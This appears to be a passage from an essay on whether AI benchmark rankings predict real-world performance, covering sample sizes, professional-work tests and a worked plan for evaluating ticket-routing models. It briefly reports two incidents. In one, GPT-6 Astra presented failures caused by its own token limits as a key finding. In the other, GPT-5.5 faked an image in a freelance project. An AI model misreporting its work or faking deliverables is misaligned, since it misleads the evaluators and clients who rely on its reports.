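Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The tests are equally good in all three rows, and only the models differ. On JEVal, the largest early benchmark for decision models, Jev was 2.5 points behind the leader, so the lower rows are probably a better guide for choosing among the leading models.

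Near-ties are common among established models too. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranks 39 language models. Only 18.4% of adjacent pairs in the ranking had non-overlapping confidence intervals on summarisation, and only 2.6% did on topic extraction. On question answering, the top model was statistically tied with 15 others. Models whose intervals overlap slightly can still differ significantly, so these percentages somewhat understate how many adjacent pairs differ.

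It is also hard to tell whether a ranking has carried over when it covers only a few models. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders. One of these matches the benchmark exactly, and four more differ only by swapping two neighbours, so chance alone would produce a match at least that close one time in 24. A study of five decision models would need almost perfect agreement to provide much evidence that the ranking had carried over.

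The ImageNet re-test and the general factor therefore give only weak support to an early ranking of decision models. The user tests in October are some evidence against such a ranking, since Jev beat OpenAI's model at sorting search results but lost to it at finding failures. One reversal doesn't rule out a general factor, which would allow models to have different strengths.

### Tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

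The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six met the standard.

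In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a round of the same kind that Epoch had run in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

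*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores a model by the share of items it meets on a rubric for human work. Epoch could hand a task over to a model that scored 100%, but if the model scored 65%, somebody would still have to find and fix its mistakes, and the items it missed may be the hardest. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

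Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks in October, when Astra was three points ahead on the index. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's next model gained 17 points on those tasks and OpenAI's gained none, although both moved up the index. The near-tie on the index did not show this difference, which would have mattered to a buyer with work like Epoch's.

The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks because it is based on few tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average difference would then have a standard error of 25/√11 ≈ 7.5 points, so the gap would be a little over two standard errors.

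The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Leaving it out makes the models look worse at Epoch's work as a whole than they are.

The other model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in another test based on professional work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They still judged the model bad at software engineering. Both results could be right, since Epoch's tasks and the GDPx tasks require different mixes of skills.

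A composite index can hide such differences even when its component scores show them. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the earlier GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the full index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A software company that looked only at the overall ranking would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

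### The right order with the wrong distances

Some decisions depend on how far apart models are, such as whether a better model is worth twice the price. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows that the distances can be unreliable even when the order is stable. The study estimates how fast AI became cheaper between January 2025 and July 2026 for a given level of capability. Zhu combined 4,605 benchmark scores into a capability estimate for each model, then fitted

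log(price) = α + β × capability + δ

where β measures how much more a capable model costs, and δ has a separate value for each month. A fall in δ means that the same capability has become cheaper. The average list price rose slightly over the period, but the models on sale became much more capable. The estimated fall therefore depends on that gain in capability multiplied by β.

Ten benchmarks link the older models to the newer ones on the capability scale. Six showed signs consistent with contamination, so Zhu repeated the analysis without them. The order of the 496 models hardly changed (the rank correlation with the original order was 0.998), but the spacing between them did. Under two of the three ways of handling errors in the capability estimates, β fell by about half. The table shows the estimated yearly fall in price, in logarithms and as a percentage.

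| How Zhu handled errors in capability | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the plausible values (planned in advance) | 0.51 (40%) | 0.34 (29%) |
| Pulling uncertain estimates towards the average | 0.75 (53%) | 0.35 (30%) |
| Treating the estimates as exact | 0.89 (59%) | 0.38 (32%) |

Removing the six benchmarks lowered the yearly rate by 0.40 and 0.51 in the last two rows. In the first row, which shows the analysis Zhu planned in advance, the rate fell by only 0.17 and the interval includes zero, so that analysis does not establish a change. Zhu doesn't know which of the three methods is best for these data. The signs of contamination may also have other causes, because models from different years differ in more than their training data.

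Even a correlation of 0.998 leaves room for movement among 496 models. For *n* models with a rank correlation of ρ, the average squared change in rank is

(1 − ρ)(*n*² − 1) / 6

which is 82 here, so a typical model moved about nine places. That matters to a buyer choosing among the top five. The leading models may have moved less than most, because testers run them on more benchmarks and Zhu's estimates for them are the most precise.

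### When to expect a ranking to hold

It is easier to show that a ranking fails when a condition is missing than that it holds when the condition is met. In the table, "shown" means researchers have found that the ranking largely held when the condition was met, at least for the models named. "Conjectured" means the condition is plausible, but nobody has established that meeting it is enough.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
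|---|---|---|
| The test and the use are nearly the same task | Shown for weather models and some robot control models | AI forecasts kept their lead in daily use, and a simulator matched to one laboratory made only small ranking errors |
| The models are far apart | Shown between language-model benchmarks | 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart kept their order, though π0 and π0-FAST are a counterexample among robots |
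| Contamination helped all the models about equally | Shown for 47 older language models | Almost no reordering, but a model trained on the answers fell 17 places |
| The metric rewards what the user needs | Conjectured | Changing the metric reordered rain forecasts and cell models |
| The buyer runs the models as the testers did | Conjectured | Changing the cut-off reordered decision models |
| A general factor extends to the new kind of model | Conjectured for decision models | It is strong among language models and weaker in physical AI |
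| Users keep checking the ranking against new results | Conjectured | Only weather services do this every day |

The gap between models' scores is the easiest of these conditions for a buyer of decision models to check. On JEVal, Jev was almost 29 points ahead of the small open model Kev-0.8b, so it is reasonable to expect Jev to do better on most similar jobs. If another model beats Jev by only two points, the benchmark is little help in predicting which of the two will do better on the buyer's own work.

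## What a real-world comparison of competing models needs to show

When two models are only a couple of points apart on a benchmark, a buyer has to compare them on real work. The comparison can go wrong in the same ways as the benchmark, unless it meets ten requirements:

1. State the use and the decision. A test that finds the best model for drafting replies to customers doesn't settle whether a company can send those drafts unchecked.
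2. Sample the tasks from actual work. A hand-picked task may happen to suit one model. In OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*, an accounting start-up reports that Astra finished a 50-tab workbook in half the time its predecessor took. Another firm can't tell from one workbook how the two would compare on its own clients' taxes.
3. Give every model the same tools, instructions and tuning effort. EconoTimes (2026) reports that on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness but 99.9% in a different set-up. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted the higher score.
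4. Include the current method and a cheap alternative. The best of three models may still do worse than what the company does now.
5. Have people who do such work grade the results blind. Outsiders miss faults that matter on the job, and graders who know the models' names may favour the one they expect to win.
6. Record cost, delay and the price of each kind of error. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra matched Claude Fable 5 as a coding agent at less than half the cost per task.
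7. Run each task several times. A model can answer the same question differently each time, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this typically adds more noise than the choice of questions does.
8. Name the exact model version. Jev was at version 1.13.0 in late September, but by October *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) was testing version 1.14.0.
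9. Declare interests. OpenAI launched Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", while Artificial Analysis placed it five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on its Intelligence Index.
10. Fix the plan in advance. If two models are equally good and a tester tries ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

Some of these requirements overlap with Tang and Zheng's checklist for papers on decision models.

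### How many tasks are enough

If a model gets 80 of 100 cases right, its score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way. That is too wide to distinguish most competing models.

Suppose that one model succeeds on 70% of tasks and another on 75%. A tester wants a 5% significance level and 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each model gets its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per model is

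*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The result is about 1,250 tasks per model.

The test can be much smaller if both models do the same tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. Tasks that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect which one comes out ahead. If *d* is the share of tasks on which only one of them succeeds, the number needed is roughly

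*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With *d* at 15%, about 470 tasks are enough. The table shows how quickly the number grows as the gap narrows.

| Success rates | Separate tasks, per model | Same tasks, 15% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 120 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 470 |
| 70% and 72% | 8,070 | 2,940 |

The saving depends on the models tending to fail on the same tasks. If their successes were unrelated, models with success rates of 70% and 75% would have different outcomes on 40% of tasks, and testing them on the same tasks would save nothing.

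For pass/fail results, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one model passes and the other fails. Suppose that out of 470 tasks, the better model alone passes 47 and the other alone passes 24. The test statistic is (47 − 24)/√(47 + 24) = 2.7, which is above 1.96, so the difference is significant at the 5% level.

A test that is too small can also exaggerate the winner's lead. If two models are tested on the same 100 tasks and their results differ on 15% of them, the gap between their scores has to reach about 7.6 points to be significant. If the true difference is 5 points, any significant result in favour of the better model will overstate the difference by at least half.

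Published error bars may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors in language-model tests are 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is 50% too small, a lead reported as two standard errors is actually one. Evaluators can make this mistake by counting three runs of the same task, or five tickets from the same customer, as independent cases.

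Comparing many models requires even more tasks, because each comparison adds another chance of a false result. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison with a correction for this and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

### Would a client accept the work?

Two large tests compare AI output with a professional's version of the same work. OpenAI staff built one, described in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the other, described in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

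| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations, drawing on their own work | Mostly past projects by paid freelancers |
| Number of tasks | 1,320, of which 220 are public | 240, of which 10 are public |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for graders | Which version is better? | Would a reasonable client accept the AI's version? |
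| Best result at launch, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1: as good or better in 47.6% of comparisons | Manus: 2.5% of projects |
| Best later result | GPT-5.2 Pro: 74% (February 2026) | Claude Fable 5: 15.8% (less than a year after launch) |

The later GDPval figure comes from *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which also reports that the best Remote Labor Index score at the time was 4%. Most of the index's freelance projects require designs, video, audio or 3D models, while most GDPval tasks involve research and writing. The choice of tasks therefore greatly affects how capable AI appears.

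For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked the fields where they expect AI to earn the most and left out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored just 12%. None of the three scores can be used to estimate how much professional work AI can do in general, so a company should look for the tasks most like its own.

The Remote Labor Index, with 240 projects, is small for ranking models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later results in which Fable 5 completed about 38 projects, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20 and GPT-5.5 completed 15. Fable 5's lead of 18 over Opus is statistically significant however much the two models' successes overlap, but Opus's lead of five over GPT-5.5 would not be significant even if Opus had completed every project that GPT-5.5 did.

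Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. The testers raised it because Fable's tokens cost more and a lower limit would have cut off many projects. That is a fair way to find out what each model can do, but a buyer with $50 per project still doesn't know which one to choose. The tools a model used also affected its results. At launch, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a desktop.

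The GDPval comparison had similar weaknesses. Patwardhan and colleagues ran Claude through its public website and OpenAI's models with a set of tools they had prepared. In a separate experiment, a better prompt combined with other changes, such as picking the best of four attempts, raised GPT-5's results by about 5 points. Putting this effort into only one of two closely matched models could change which one ranks higher.

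GDPval's graders worked in the occupation being tested and saw the versions without labels, but they could sometimes guess the source because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok occasionally gave its own name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time. GDPval collected three outputs per task and had three people grade each, to limit the effect of individual opinions and lucky outputs.

Graders for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the projects failed. Two graders who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94.2% of the time, so the 94.4% agreement is weak evidence that the actual graders noticed the same faults.

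Human grading is expensive, and an AI judge can replace only part of it. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to match human decisions on older models, then used it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.90). A buyer might therefore use an AI judge to shortlist models, but not to decide whether the top-ranked model is good enough.

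Both tests leave out much of what makes office work difficult. The model gets complete instructions, can't question a client or coordinate with colleagues, and hands in the result once. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A model that is good at asking for missing information would get no credit for that in either test.

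### What checking costs

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model would save. On the public tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. But somebody has to check the model's work and do the task again if it isn't good enough, so the expected time is

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* the share of its deliverables that beat the professional's, and *H* the professional's own time. Reviewing took 109 minutes. GPT-5 had a *w* of 39%, which makes *T* about 360 minutes, so the professional would finish only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With GPT-4o, at 12.5%, the professional would take longer than without it.

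If the model itself takes negligible time, using it saves time only when *w* is greater than *R*/*H*, or 27%. A buyer should therefore measure how long each model's work takes to check. A slightly weaker model could be the better purchase if its mistakes are easier to spot.

The estimate leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that go unnoticed. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, a category for harmful errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Two models with the same success rate could differ greatly in how often they make such errors.

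### When the user is part of the test

A correct answer helps only if the user gets it and acts on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups could each consult one language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search.

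| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the group read closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations. They suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which about a third were correct, and users were poor at picking the right ones. In one case, two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other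 to lie down in a dark room.

Cheaper tests did not predict these failures. In several cases, models scored above 80% on medical exam questions matched to the scenario, while fewer than 20% of their users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the users with a language model playing the patient. These simulated users did better than real ones, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to real users' success.

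The order of the models may have changed too. When tested alone, Llama 3 was best at naming conditions and Command R+ was worst, but in conversations with users, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often. The confidence intervals for the conversations overlap, so the change in order could be due to chance.

The trial meets several requirements that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't. Its baseline was people's usual method, and participants were randomly assigned a model without knowing which one. The researchers registered their plan in advance and disclosed where they departed from it after technical faults. METR's randomised trial with programmers also measured what people achieved with AI, but it didn't compare models.

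However, the participants were not ill or frightened, there were only ten scenarios, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions. The result is a good reason to include users in a test, but it doesn't show how today's models would perform.

### Objections to testing in the field

The models in a field test may be obsolete by the time the test is finished. The Oxford group collected its data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026, after newer models had replaced all three it tested. Tasks can also go out of date. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks were set at a time that has since passed, so a model could look up what happened next.

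A company can still use the method after the result is out of date. Once it has collected its cases and agreed on the right answers, it can test a new model by running the same cases again, which takes minutes for a decision model. The company should replace some cases regularly, both to keep up with changes in its work and to avoid tuning its prompts to the old cases.

Cost is a more serious objection. GDPval's design needs 1,980 comparisons per model on the public tasks. Each takes an expert over an hour, which adds up to about a year of full-time work per model, and few buyers could justify that. But a buyer with one kind of task needs fewer cases than a benchmark covering 44 occupations, and can stop when the remaining uncertainty no longer affects the choice. If the 95% interval for the difference between two models lies within limits fixed in advance, such as 5 points either way, the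 buyer can treat them as equal and choose the cheaper one.

Finally, a result from one company may not hold at another. Researchers who want a general ranking therefore need to test at many sites, as in RoboColosseum's robot trials, but a buyer only needs a result that holds for their own work. *Jev-ToM* (2026) reviews several evaluations of Jev and concludes that they support testing a decision model on the kind of decision it will be used for, with the options it will choose from. Epoch AI did something similar when it tested language models on its own work.

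These objections make it impractical to test every model in the field, but a buyer can work in stages. Benchmarks are good enough to rule out models that are far behind, too slow or too expensive. The buyer can then choose among the remaining few, including any only a few points behind the benchmark leader, by testing them on its own cases. Monitoring after the purchase shows whether the result holds on new work.

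### A plan for one support queue

Suppose a company receives 5,000 support tickets a week, and staff read each one and send it to billing, technical, account or sales. The company wants to know whether a decision model should do this instead. The company's figures are invented, but the models and their prices are real.

Three models are on the shortlist. The first is Jev. The second is Microsoft-Decision-1, which Smith describes as built for jobs including routing, classification and prioritisation. The third is an open model that the company could run on its own computers. It belongs to the Decision 2.0 family, which ranges from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters according to *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026).

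1. *Write down the decision.* The company will adopt the model with the lowest total cost per 1,000 tickets if it saves at least $200 compared with staff. If two models are within $50 of each other, it will take the one that is easier to run. A manager dates and files the plan, including any links between the testers and the sellers.

2. *Put a price on errors.* Routing a ticket by hand takes two minutes and costs $1. A misrouted ordinary ticket wastes ten minutes and costs $5. A misrouted urgent ticket, such as a failed payout before a deadline, costs $40 on average in refunds and lost customers.

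3. *Draw the tickets.* The company takes 850 at random from the last two months, no more than one per customer, and sets aside 200 for practice. The other 650 are for the test. With three models there are three pairs to compare, and allowing for this raises the number needed to detect a 5-point difference in accuracy from about 470 to 630. The company adds 300 more urgent tickets to the test because errors on these are rare but expensive, and gives them less weight in the totals.

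4. *Agree on the right answers.* Two experienced support workers label each ticket separately, without seeing any model's answer or where the ticket originally went. A third settles disagreements. At a minute per label, 1,150 tickets take the first two workers about 38 hours.

5. *Choose the wording.* Jev tends to follow an option's name over its written definition, and *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) found the same in two similar open models. In the usual case, as *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out, the name and the definition lead to the same answer. But if this company's account team handles failed payouts, a model may send them to billing anyway. The testers try the same three wordings with every model on the practice tickets, keep each model's best one and then freeze it.

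6. *Set the cut-offs.* Acting on an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*) dollars for an ordinary ticket. This is less than the $1 for routing by hand when *p* is above 0.8. For an urgent ticket, *p* has to be above 0.975. Stated probabilities may be wrong, so the testers correct them for each model on the practice tickets. They also have to use the probabilities themselves. Jev's separate confidence score is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and with four options a probability of 0.85 becomes a confidence of 0.80.

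7. *Run the test.* Each model, under a recorded version number, routes every test ticket three times with the options in a different order. The three runs count as one case. A small general language model does the same as the cheap alternative, with its option probabilities read directly.

The results might look like this per 1,000 tickets, of which 100 are urgent. Models A, B and C are hypothetical, and the table assumes that staff make no mistakes.

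| Method | Accuracy if it routed everything | Left to staff | Ordinary tickets misrouted | Urgent tickets misrouted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | – | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 |
| Small language model | 88% | 350 | 35 | 2 | $605 |
| Model A | 91% | 250 | 30 | 5 | $600 |
| Model B | 89% | 300 | 25 | 1 | $465 |
| Model C | 86% | 450 | 20 | 1 | $590 |

Model A is the most accurate and leaves staff the least work, but Model B is $135 cheaper because it misroutes fewer urgent tickets. Ranking the models by accuracy would put A first, although it is barely cheaper than the small language model.

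This result depends on the extra urgent tickets. The random sample alone would contain only about 65, of which A would misroute about three and B one or none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 365 urgent tickets, the expected numbers are 18 and 4, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

The price of the models hardly matters. Jevals lists Jev at $0.042 per million input tokens, so 1,000 tickets of 1,000 tokens each cost about 4 cents. One misrouted ordinary ticket costs as much as about 120,000 calls. Jev's typical delay of under half a second doesn't matter either, because customers in this queue wait hours for a reply.

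If the company considers sending doubtful tickets to a larger language model instead of to staff, it should first test the whole arrangement. *Jev-ToM* cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which Jev and language models made some of the same mistakes when judging answers, which limited the benefit of passing cases on.

Next, the company tries Model B on new tickets for four weeks, randomly choosing whether the model or a person routes each one. It then compares how long customers in the two groups wait for a solution and how often they have to write again. This can reveal problems that a test on the labelled tickets can't. For example, support workers may trust the model's routing and spend longer on tickets that belong to another team.

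If the trial goes well, each month staff check a random sample of 300 tickets that Model B has routed. At the error rate in the table, they should find about 11 mistakes, and 20 or more would be a clear warning. Counting only the tickets that teams send back would miss errors that nobody corrects. Before switching to a new version from the seller, the company runs it on the labelled tickets and a batch of recent ones.
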